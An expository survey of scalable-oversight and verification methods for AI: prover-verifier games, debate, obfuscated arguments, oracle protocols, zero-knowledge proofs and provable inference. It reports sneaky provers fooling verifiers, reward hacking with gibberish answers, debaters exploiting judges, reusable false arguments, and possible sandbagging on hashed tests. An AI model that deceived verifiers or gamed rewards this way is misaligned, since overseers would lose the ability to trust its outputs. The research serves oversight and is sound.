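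A frozen verifier can still help train a model if it doesn't decide the reward. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a trained verifier criticised a model's attempts, but the reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one, so the model could not raise its reward by fooling the verifier. The share of problems solved on the final attempt rose by a third, and the share solved on the first attempt, before any criticism, rose by about 30 per cent.

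Joint training can also go wrong without any deception. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a danger in training one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions. If the model is rewarded for recognising wrong solutions, it can write empty ones that are easy to reject. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which a model becomes too ready to approve its own work. The researchers found that training the verifier on labelled examples didn't fully prevent this, so they added a penalty for approving items that fail.

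A verifier can also reject good work by inventing faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternated between improving a verifier of mathematical proofs and using it to improve the model that wrote them. A further check on the verifier's criticisms greatly reduced the number of invented faults. Kirchner's attacks tested only for false acceptances, but B also needs to know how often its verifier rejects a right answer.

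Another approach trains the verifier on single steps. In *SPC* (2025), a sneaky model replaces one step of a solution with a faulty one, and a critic tries to spot it. To confirm that the new step is wrong, the researchers have another model finish the solution many times from each version. They keep the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75 per cent of the time and the altered one never does. With this method, people don't have to mark every step, but the right final answer must still be known.

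### Neural interactive proofs

In the games described so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier can't ask questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) allows several rounds and describes different protocols in the same terms: the players, who can speak to whom and when, and what each player gains or loses. The verifier wants the right answer but can't find it alone. Any prover could find it, but its aims partly conflict with the verifier's.

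| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Format | Problems covered in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil's game | 1 | 1 | One message and a verdict | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | 1 | One message each and a verdict | MA |
| Debate | 2 | 1 | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | 1 | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| The same with two provers | 2 | 1 | Several rounds | NEXP |
| Zero-knowledge version, one prover | 1 | 3 | Several rounds | PSPACE |
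| Zero-knowledge version, two provers | 2 | 3 | Several rounds | NEXP |

MA is like NP, except that the verifier can toss coins and may occasionally be wrong. NEXP includes problems whose certificates are exponentially long. The last column applies to idealised players and doesn't predict what a trained network can check.

In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, one prover helps the verifier and the other tries to mislead it. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) uses this arrangement and also lets the verifier decline to answer, so a misleading message does not necessarily lead to a confident mistake.

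Hammond and Adam-Day's main theorem links valid proof systems to equilibria through the verifier's worst-case error. Ordinary training reduces the average error. A verifier that always fails on one question in 10,000 has an average error of only 0.01 per cent, but a dishonest prover that can choose the question will choose that one. The new game therefore gives the players these losses:

verifier's loss = worst error on true claims + worst error on false claims

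prover's loss = worst error on true claims − worst error on false claims.

Both players gain when the verifier accepts true claims, and they have opposite interests on false ones. If a problem has a valid proof system, the valid systems are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game when the verifier leads. The theorem also holds for two provers that can agree on a plan beforehand but can't talk to each other during questioning. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the corresponding result for Anil's game holds only under restrictions on the players' strategies.

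The theorem doesn't provide a way to find an equilibrium. Low average error on the training examples also gives low worst-case error if the problem is regular enough, but not all problems are. Another approach is to add an adversary that searches for the questions on which the verifier does worst. The prover should learn faster than the verifier, so that it stays close to its best response as the verifier changes.

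### Training a prover to reveal less

The zero-knowledge version trains the prover to convince the verifier without revealing anything else. It adds a second verifier, which tries to extract as much information as it can from the prover, and a simulator, which tries to imitate their conversations using only the question and the correct yes-or-no answer. If the imitations have the same probabilities as the real conversations, the second verifier has learned nothing it couldn't have produced without the prover.

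The prover's loss increases with the difference between the real and imitated conversations. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a suitable equilibrium of this game is a valid zero-knowledge proof system, if the problem has one. In an experiment with small graphs, increasing this part of the prover's loss tended to reduce the difference. The trend was rough, and a weak second verifier might have failed to ask the most revealing questions.

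### Two experiments with trained verifiers

The graph experiment used 10,000 graphs with about ten nodes each. The verifier had to decide whether two graphs were the same apart from the names of their nodes, and the researchers limited its network so that it couldn't always tell on its own. With a single prover and several rounds, the verifier became almost perfectly accurate. The prover helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone.

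Anil's game, debate and the two-prover version brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple interactive solution. The verifier picks a node in one graph and queries the prover for a similar node in the other. In Anil's game the verifier can't send queries, and the method is harder to learn with two provers.

The other experiment was closer to what B might face. GPT-4o, as the prover, discussed Python programs with a weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, which had to decide whether each program did what its written description required. For each task, the researchers took two human solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one. The median change was seven characters. Over eight rounds, they fine-tuned both models on conversations in which the verifier reached the right verdict.

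All the protocols made the verifier somewhat more accurate than one trained alone. The largest gains, about 11 per cent, came from neural interactive proofs with one or two provers. The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols had far fewer of these cases than the lone verifier, and the two-prover version had the fewest.

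The 11 per cent probably overstates the benefit of talking to a prover. The lone verifier initially accepted few programs, and training only on its correct verdicts made this worse. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the right answers during training, it became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. The same correction reduced repeated failures for every protocol, especially debate.

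### Soundness that a model has learned

The main objection to all these methods is that a trained verifier has learned to resist the provers it was trained against, while soundness must hold against every possible prover. The graph-shuffling protocol has an error bound that holds for every prover, but nobody has such a bound for a verifier that has learned to grade mathematics. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes guarantees that cover every prover's strategy from those that hold only on average over tasks. Self-Proving models avoid the problem by training only the prover and keeping the verifier fixed.

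The gap matters in practice because reinforcement learning is good at finding a verifier's mistakes. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model being trained on mathematics produced empty symbols and gibberish that a trained verifier accepted as answers. The verifier became more vulnerable to such tricks as training went on.

A better verifier reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two verifiers with a panel of reference models on medical and scientific answers. The stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel 92 per cent of the time. But when it newly marked a requirement as met during training, the panel disagreed in 15 to 21 per cent of medical cases and 19 to 28 per cent of scientific ones. These shares didn't rise as training continued.

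Anil and colleagues respond to the objection by attacking the finished verifier with much stronger provers. This is a far better test than the verifier's accuracy during training, but they accept that false proofs may exist that are hard to find. If B's developer runs one attack on 300 new questions and B never accepts a wrong answer, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that this attack works on fewer than 1 per cent of such questions. A different attack could still work more often.

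Kirchner and colleagues require soundness only against provers from the same family of models as the helpful one, since those are the models B will question. This is reasonable if B knows what A is, but it doesn't cover a stronger model or one trained in another way. They also say their attacks are far from complete. Two of the attacks counted as successful only if about 95 per cent of the prover's answers were wrong and these wrong answers scored as high on average as the helpful prover's right ones. An attack could therefore count as a failure and still get many wrong answers past the verifier.

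Hammond and Adam-Day's theorem covers every prover, but only at an equilibrium of the worst-case game. Their experiments didn't use their more advanced methods for finding such an equilibrium, and the code experiment tested each verifier with the provers it was trained with. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the work shouldn't "be understood as guaranteeing safety".

Learning theory offers a possible middle position. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies when a verifier can learn, from a sample of problems, to reject every faulty line of reasoning about a new problem of the same kind, however persuasive. The guarantee is still an average over problems, so A could look for the ones on which the verifier fails. What the verifier can learn also depends on whether it trains on all of a problem's few correct solutions or on one random solution out of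 many.

Once A finds a false argument that B accepts, A can reuse it, and the argument will probably work on every copy of B. B's developer can make the search harder by keeping B's weights private, because directly optimising a message against B requires access to them. But A could still practise on a similar model, so the developer has to keep collecting successful deceptions and retraining B on them, as Kirchner and colleagues did between rounds.

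The training also produces a model that is good at deception. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that a prover trained to mislead a weaker model might also manipulate people. In Kirchner's experiment, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same network with different instructions. If A's developer releases such a network as a helpful prover, anyone who can change its instructions may be able to make it act as the sneaky one.

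## Two opposed models before a judge

A verifier that questions or grades A has to find the flaw in a false claim by itself. Debate gives this job to a second prover, C, which argues against A. B, now called the judge, only has to recognise the flaw once C has pointed to it, which is often far easier. Someone who would never find the one error in a 300-page calculation can see at once that a line on page 212 gives 7 × 8 as 54.

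In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly.

1. Both models see the question.
2. Each gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for instance the model that "said the most useful true thing".
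5. Each model tries to maximise its chance of winning, and one model's win is the other's loss.

The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of objections. In an example from "AI Safety via Debate", one model recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither discusses other relevant considerations, such as the weather or the beaches. If both models are strong and always choose their best objection, the outcome of one exchange is evidence about all the exchanges they could have had.

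### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues show how a debate can settle a count that the judge could not carry out. Suppose A claims that there are 7 prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are 6. A must say how many are in each half of the range, and C points to a half where A's count is wrong. They repeat this with that half until a single number is left for the judge to check.

| Range in dispute | A's count | A's counts for the two halves | C disputes |
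|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

B checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, then checks whether 15 is prime. It isn't, so A loses. A could not have avoided this by splitting the total differently, because when a total is false, at least one of the two counts that add up to it is also false. If A's total had been right, A could have given the right count at every stage, and C would have had nothing false to point to. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the primes up to 2^100 takes 100 rounds and still ends with a single number to check.

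Debate can settle every problem in PSPACE if the judge is a fast program and both debaters play perfectly. A single prover can also prove the answers to all of these problems, but adding a second prover allows different kinds of steps. The single-prover protocol for counting solutions rewrites a formula as a polynomial, and nobody can rewrite a lawyer's opinion of a contract that way. The last step of a debate only has to be something that B can check or look up.

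Complexity theorists represent such a step as a question to an oracle, which gives answers without showing how it reached them. *How to Avoid Debate* explains that the oracle could stand for human judgement or a large database such as the web. The theorem about debate still holds when the computation consults an oracle, but the theorem about single provers does not.

The same paper points out that debate needs conditions that may not hold. The two models must be equally capable and have a real incentive to oppose each other, and one of them must argue for the truth. If C is a copy of A and has the same false belief, neither will raise the error.

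### Debates about a text the judge has not read

In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The debaters could not fake pixels. Irving and colleagues consider this essential, because there is no point in debating whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

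*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the image with a science-fiction story. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not, which is close to B's original problem. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds, writing at the same time and using at most 150 words per turn. They could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

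For comparison, the researchers tested consultancy, in which a single model argued for an assigned answer and the judge could question the model. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. The human results come from 21 people who had passed a trial phase and judged 47 questions each.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of the language model | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
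| A single persuader | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate from an earlier study) |

Debate gave the language model judge more than half the benefit of reading the story. After reading a debate, people were at least 75 per cent confident in about two thirds of their judgements, and 94 per cent of those confident judgements were right. The language model was overconfident, so its stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right.

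To make the models more persuasive, the researchers had each one write several versions of an argument and kept the most persuasive version. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single persuaders did. Debate helped because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts of all the debates and consultancies that people had misjudged. In debates, people usually erred because the debater defending the right answer argued weakly, often with badly chosen quotations. In consultancies, they most often failed to get the important quotations from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that in an earlier study with human experts, many errors likewise arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent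 that has read the same text can supply what the first model leaves out. Letting people question the debaters, however, did not make their judgments more accurate.

Much of the benefit came from the verified quotations. Judges did worse when the debaters could only argue, and they did better with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Without verification, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out. The method therefore needs a trusted program that holds the text. It may also work less well for knowledge that a model absorbed in training, because the model often can't trace that knowledge to a source that B could consult.

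Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the test with other models and two more tasks with a hidden article. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. Debate again beat both the single persuader and unaided answering, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than alone. Every judge did best when it could read the article, so if A can show B the text, B should read it instead of relying on a debate about it.

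### When the judge can see everything

When only the debaters can read the article, debate may help only by passing some of its text to the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore added six tasks with nothing hidden, where the debaters' only possible advantages were better reasoning or more knowledge. Debate still beat the single persuader. But on the five text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 was only somewhat more accurate with debate than when answering alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did better without debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself.

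Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the single persuader is easy to beat, because it had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In a more realistic comparison, the stronger model chose its own answer. A judge that heard only this model was about as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge caught many more wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more right ones.

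The models in these 2024 experiments are now far behind the best. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used newer models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids. The first model proposed a solution and defended it, while a critic could agree or disagree. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, which averages the judge's success at identifying right solutions and at identifying wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

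| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

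Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that gained, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarise. The researchers note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but B can test for both conditions before relying on a critic. With a set of solved problems, it can see whether C spots errors that B misses and whether B checks C's objections.

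The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal neither helped nor hurt. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. These experiments support having a second model look for errors, but they provide little evidence for the step-by-step narrowing that the theory depends on.

The most recent results are worse for language models as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners were ever in commercial use. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The debates involved no hidden text and no program to verify quotations.

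| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single persuader | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The figures for the two language models come from tests in which the researchers did not tell them to hold any particular belief. Sonnet's decline may be due to chance. In most of the other settings, debate gave language models no gain comparable to people's. People did benefit, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options. It is also well below the 88 per cent in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, although the questions and judges differed. One plausible reason is that the debaters could support a false claim with evidence that nobody checked.

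Models can also be trained to debate, as Irving and colleagues originally intended. Carro and colleagues cite two studies of such training from 2026. In one, training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, models trained through debate exploited the reward less than models trained in the ordinary way with feedback from an AI model.

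### Errors that neither debater can find

The prime-counting debate works only if C can tell which half of the range has the false count. C could always do this with unlimited computing power, but a real model often can't.

Suppose N is a 600-digit number, the product of two large primes, and A claims that N is prime. C can be sure this is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose B can only check divisions. A argues that no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides N. When C disputes this, A splits the range in two and claims that neither half contains a divisor.

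One of these claims is false, but neither C nor A knows which. If C picks the half without the divisor, everything A then says about it is true, and A wins. It takes about 1,000 halvings to get down to a single number, so C has about one chance in 2^1000 of guessing correctly every time. A can therefore win with a claim that both debaters know is false.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. B can't solve it by letting C win for objecting that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest C could say the same about a long argument with no errors.

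### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses part of the difficulty. The 2018 theory assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In the 2023 protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random.

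*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post about this work, gives the simplest version. Suppose A must follow a written plan to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Some steps require human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has clear methodological flaws.

1. A writes out every step of the review, including its prediction of what an expert would say wherever the plan calls for judgement.
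2. C points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. B checks that step, asking an expert at most one question, and decides the debate on the result.

The expert gets the same number of questions however long the review is. C can check each step in turn, so it does about as much work as A and can find an error at any step.

The protocol assumes that people can judge every step and that the steps are few enough to write out. The argument about N would need about 10^300 divisions, too many to write out. The blog post concedes that many real tasks may also require too many steps. A model may reach an answer quickly with shortcuts learned from its training data, while an argument that people could follow might be as long as the training data itself.

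Expanding only the disputed step makes the debate much shorter, but it brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. If an argument has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 simpler ones, the full version has a million. A debate in two stages needs only 2,000, since A writes out the first 1,000, C picks one, and A expands it. But C may know that one of the first 1,000 steps is wrong without knowing which one to pick.

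The post suggests letting C set A a related problem in which C has secretly planted the answer. In the dispute about N, C could choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask A which range contains a divisor of the product. C knows the answer because it chose the primes, just as B knew which graph it had shuffled. If A can't answer, its claims about where the divisors of N lie deserve little trust. The post gives cases where this approach works and cases where it fails, but no general solution.

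In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proposed prover-estimator debate, another protocol that breaks a problem into smaller ones. According to Elasky and colleagues, it is meant to reduce the risk of arguments that are persuasive but hard for a judge to evaluate. Elasky and colleagues used a simpler format in their experiments and did not test this protocol.

### Doing without the opponent

*How to Avoid Debate* goes back to a single prover, so B no longer needs an equally capable opponent that tells the truth. The computation may still query an oracle, such as an expert or a database, and B should need far fewer queries than the computation makes.

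Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that this can't work for every computation. If the result depends on every oracle answer, B has to check them all. The paper therefore covers two special cases. In the first, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. One protocol for this case works as follows.

1. A carries out the computation and lists every question for the oracle, together with the answer.
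2. A sends B a short fingerprint of the list, made with a hash function. This commits A to the list, because A can't feasibly find a different list with the same fingerprint.
3. A proves, without sending the whole list, that it has a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
4. B picks 2/ε entries at random, and A reveals them. B puts the same questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

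If more than a fraction ε of A's answers are wrong, the chance that B's sample misses them all is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e^−2 ≈ 0.14.

For ε = 1 per cent, B asks 200 questions, whether the list has 10,000 entries or 10 million. The paper guarantees a soundness error of at most one half for the whole protocol, and B can lower this error by repeating the protocol.

The second case allows any computation of reasonable size, but the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree. As in the protocol for counting solutions, a false polynomial will almost certainly differ from the true one at a random point, so B needs to query the oracle only once. Any database can be turned into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do this for an expert's judgement.

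In the table, a protocol with parameter σ has a soundness error of 2^−σ. The letter d stands for the number of stages in a computation whose later questions depend on earlier answers. The query counts for the first two protocols leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Computation | B's questions to the oracle | Provers it is sound against | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, and no question depends on an earlier answer | σ/ε | All | None |
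| Robust, and questions may depend on earlier answers | σd/ε | All | None |
| Robust, and questions may depend on earlier answers | 2/ε | Those with limited computing power | Collision-resistant hash functions |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | 1 | Those with limited computing power | The SIS problem is hard |

A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. The SIS (short integer solution) problem is to find small whole-number multipliers, not all zero, that make a given set of vectors add up to zero in modular arithmetic. If A could break the relevant assumption, it could change its answers after B revealed which ones it would check.

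Robustness is a stronger condition than it may seem. The paper's example of a task that takes a lot of work to check is a long legal contract written by a language model, but a contract may depend on a single clause. The post on obfuscated arguments cites Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained great power through a few phrases he put into state laws. If a contract has 10,000 clauses and one of them is a trap, a random check of 200 has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. In a debate, C could read the whole contract and point to the clause.

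*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making tasks more robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This corrects occasional errors of judgement, but it doesn't help if the outcome depends on one clause that B never samples. B also needs a full description of the computation it wants A to perform, which it won't have for a task that nobody knows how to do. The paper leaves the question of which realistic tasks are robust to future experiments.

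### Surviving an attack and holding a witness

A debate tests whether a claim holds up against objections, while a proof of knowledge tests whether this particular prover has the witness. In Khan's experiment, every debate had a loser even though both debaters had read the story, so losing was no evidence that a model lacked the text. Winning doesn't show that a model has the text either, since A may have guessed the right answer and won because C argued badly.

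Verified quotations are better evidence that A has the text. A model that hasn't seen an unpublished story is very unlikely to produce a long sentence from it word for word. But A could copy a quotation that C gave in an earlier round, so B should count only the quotations that A gave first. The stories in Khan's experiment were freely available online, so a model might have memorised parts of them in training. If A fails to quote the text, that is only weak evidence that A lacks it, since the weaker debaters in the experiment tended to make up quotations even though they had the story in front of them.

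The third step of the hash-based protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* is a proof of knowledge in the strict sense, because a knowledge extractor could rewind A and recover the whole list. The protocol needs such a proof because a fingerprint is much shorter than the list. A great many possible lists share the same fingerprint, and one of them will almost certainly lead to whatever result A claims. B would therefore learn nothing from a proof that such a list exists, just as B learned nothing from the fact that every remainder has an exponent. B has to know that A had a particular list before B chose which entries to check.

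## Showing knowledge without revealing it

A witness, a Lean proof and a verified quotation all show what A knows by revealing some of it. That is a problem when the knowledge is dangerous, private or valuable. A developer may need to find out whether a model can answer questions about biological weapons without circulating the answers. A hospital's model may hold patients' records. And if A is selling B the solution to a problem, B has no reason to pay after seeing it.

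### What B could have produced alone

A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the claim. Cryptographers make "learns nothing" exact by asking whether the verifier could have produced the conversation by itself. For every efficient verifier V*, including one that breaks the rules, there must be an efficient program S, called the simulator, such that for every true claim x

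S(x) ≈ everything V* sees while talking to the prover about x.

The sign ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two apart with more than a negligible advantage. The simulator S doesn't have the witness, so anything B can work out from a real conversation with A, it could also have worked out by running S without A.

The protocol for showing that two graphs differ passes this test only if B follows the rules. An honest B learns nothing new from A's answer. But Gozon and Tian (2026) point out in *Self-Proving LLMs*, notes from the same MIT course, that B could send some other graph and learn from A's answer whether that graph matches G0. To prevent this, B must first prove, in zero knowledge, that it made the graph by shuffling G0 or G1.

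### Three colours and locked boxes

Suppose A claims it can colour a graph's nodes with three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. A can prove this without revealing the colouring.

1. A swaps the three colours around at random. All the red nodes might become blue, for example, and all the blue ones red.
2. A puts each node's new colour in a locked box and sends B the boxes.
3. B picks one link at random.
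4. A unlocks the two boxes at the ends of that link, and B checks that the colours differ.

Four nodes that are all linked to one another can't be coloured this way. Whatever A puts in the boxes, at least one of the six links has the same colour at both ends, so B has at least a 1/6 chance of catching A in each round. After 76 rounds, the chance that B has missed a false claim is less than one in a million. A graph with 1,000 links needs about 13,800 rounds for the same assurance. A must swap the colours again before each round, or B could piece the colouring together link by link.

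A model would use a commitment instead of a box. It encrypts each colour with a fresh random key, sends the result, and later opens it by revealing the key. The commitment has to be hiding, meaning B can't find the colour before A opens it, and binding, meaning A can't open it to a different colour.

The simulator chooses a link in advance, gives its two ends different random colours, and colours all the other nodes green. If B asks for that link, the simulator opens the boxes at its two ends and keeps the round. If B asks for another, the simulator rewinds B and tries again. With m links, this takes about m attempts on average. Most of the boxes contain a wrong colour, but those stay closed, so B can't see inside them. The simulator doesn't need a valid colouring because it can rewind B and discard failed rounds, which a real prover can't do.

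The protocol is also a proof of knowledge, because an extractor can recover the whole colouring from any prover that always passes. It keeps the same boxes and rewinds the prover after each answer to ask about another link, until it has asked about them all.

A program can translate any claim with a short witness into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the claim is true. Every problem in NP therefore has a zero-knowledge proof, if one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. For example, A could show that it has a Lean proof of a theorem, no longer than a stated length, without revealing any of the proof. Gozon and Tian also mention an auctioneer who proves which sealed bid was highest, and a suspect who proves, without disclosing their DNA, that it differs from a sample.

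Hammond and Adam-Day tried to train a prover to be zero-knowledge, but here that property follows from the design of the protocol. A still has to run the protocol as a program, because an explanation in ordinary language may reveal more than A intends. B also learns that the claim is true, which can itself be sensitive. For example, proof that somebody has found a cheap way to make a poison may encourage others to look for it.

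### Comparing hashes of answers

For a question with one fixed answer, A and B can use a simpler method. A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint, and the only practical way to recover the text is to guess it and compare fingerprints. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed using hashes to publish tests of dangerous knowledge without publishing the answers.

Several experts write questions and hash their answers. An auditor sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts hash their answers to those too. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or whose hashes disagree, then publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer can put the questions to its model, hash the replies and count the matches. The auditor never sees the answers in readable form.

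The replies must match exactly, because "sodium chloride" and "Sodium chloride" have unrelated hashes. The answers must also be hard to guess, since anyone can hash candidates until one matches. Bricman suggests using a hash function slow enough that one core of an ordinary processor takes about a minute per guess. The table shows how long one core would need to try every candidate.

| Answer | Candidates | Time at one guess a minute |
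|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 4 minutes |
| A name from a list of 10,000 chemicals | 10,000 | about 7 days |
| Twelve random lower-case letters | about 10^17 | about 180 billion years |

With a fast hash function, an ordinary computer could try every chemical on the list in well under a second. Slow hashing requires much more computation, but somebody with 1,000 cores would still finish in ten minutes. The answer to a four-option question can be guessed in at most four tries, so no realistic slowdown protects it. A long answer helps only if it is hard to predict. A 40-letter chemical name is still one of only 10,000 possibilities if it is on the list.

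Bricman also hashes each answer together with its question, so that an attacker can't compute one table of hashes and use it for every question. But a language model can try the most likely candidates first. If the right name is among its first 50 guesses, it needs at most 50 minutes. Bricman takes this as a sign that the model already had some of the knowledge, and suggests measuring knowledge by how efficiently a party narrows down the candidates. An expert who answers at once would be at one end of this scale, and a program that tries every string of letters would be at the other.

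Hashes don't stop A from deliberately answering badly, or its developer from reporting a false score. Bricman accepts that the method, as it stands, only helps people who want to know what their own models can do.

If B also has the answer, it can test A by sending a fresh random number. A returns the hash of the number and the answer together, and B compares it with the hash it computes from its own copy. The fresh number prevents A from reusing a hash from an earlier exchange. If B doesn't have the answer, it can test guesses against the hash, so it would immediately find a yes-or-no answer. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a random key that B lacks, but B can't check the answer until A opens the commitment.

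### Proving which model gave an answer

Bricman hoped that zero-knowledge proofs would one day let a developer prove its model's score. Such a proof must show that a particular model produced particular answers, as a proof of inference does.

A company first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. When the model answers a prompt, the company proves that there are weights that match the commitment and produce this answer when the model runs with them on this prompt. The weights are the witness. Most of the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and the company can prove that the products are correct with the same kind of random test on polynomials as in the protocol for counting solutions.

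The company usually derives each random question from a hash of everything it has sent so far, instead of waiting for B to ask. This technique is called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Anyone can check the finished proof, whereas a transcript of the three-colouring protocol wouldn't convince a third party, because B could have made it up. But the company can privately try again until it gets convenient questions, so the soundness error has to be small enough to allow for an enormous number of attempts.

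These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. Solberg (2026) recounts in *Sable* that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds on average to prove the same number.

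Solberg's own system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | about 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | about 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core | about 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
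| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

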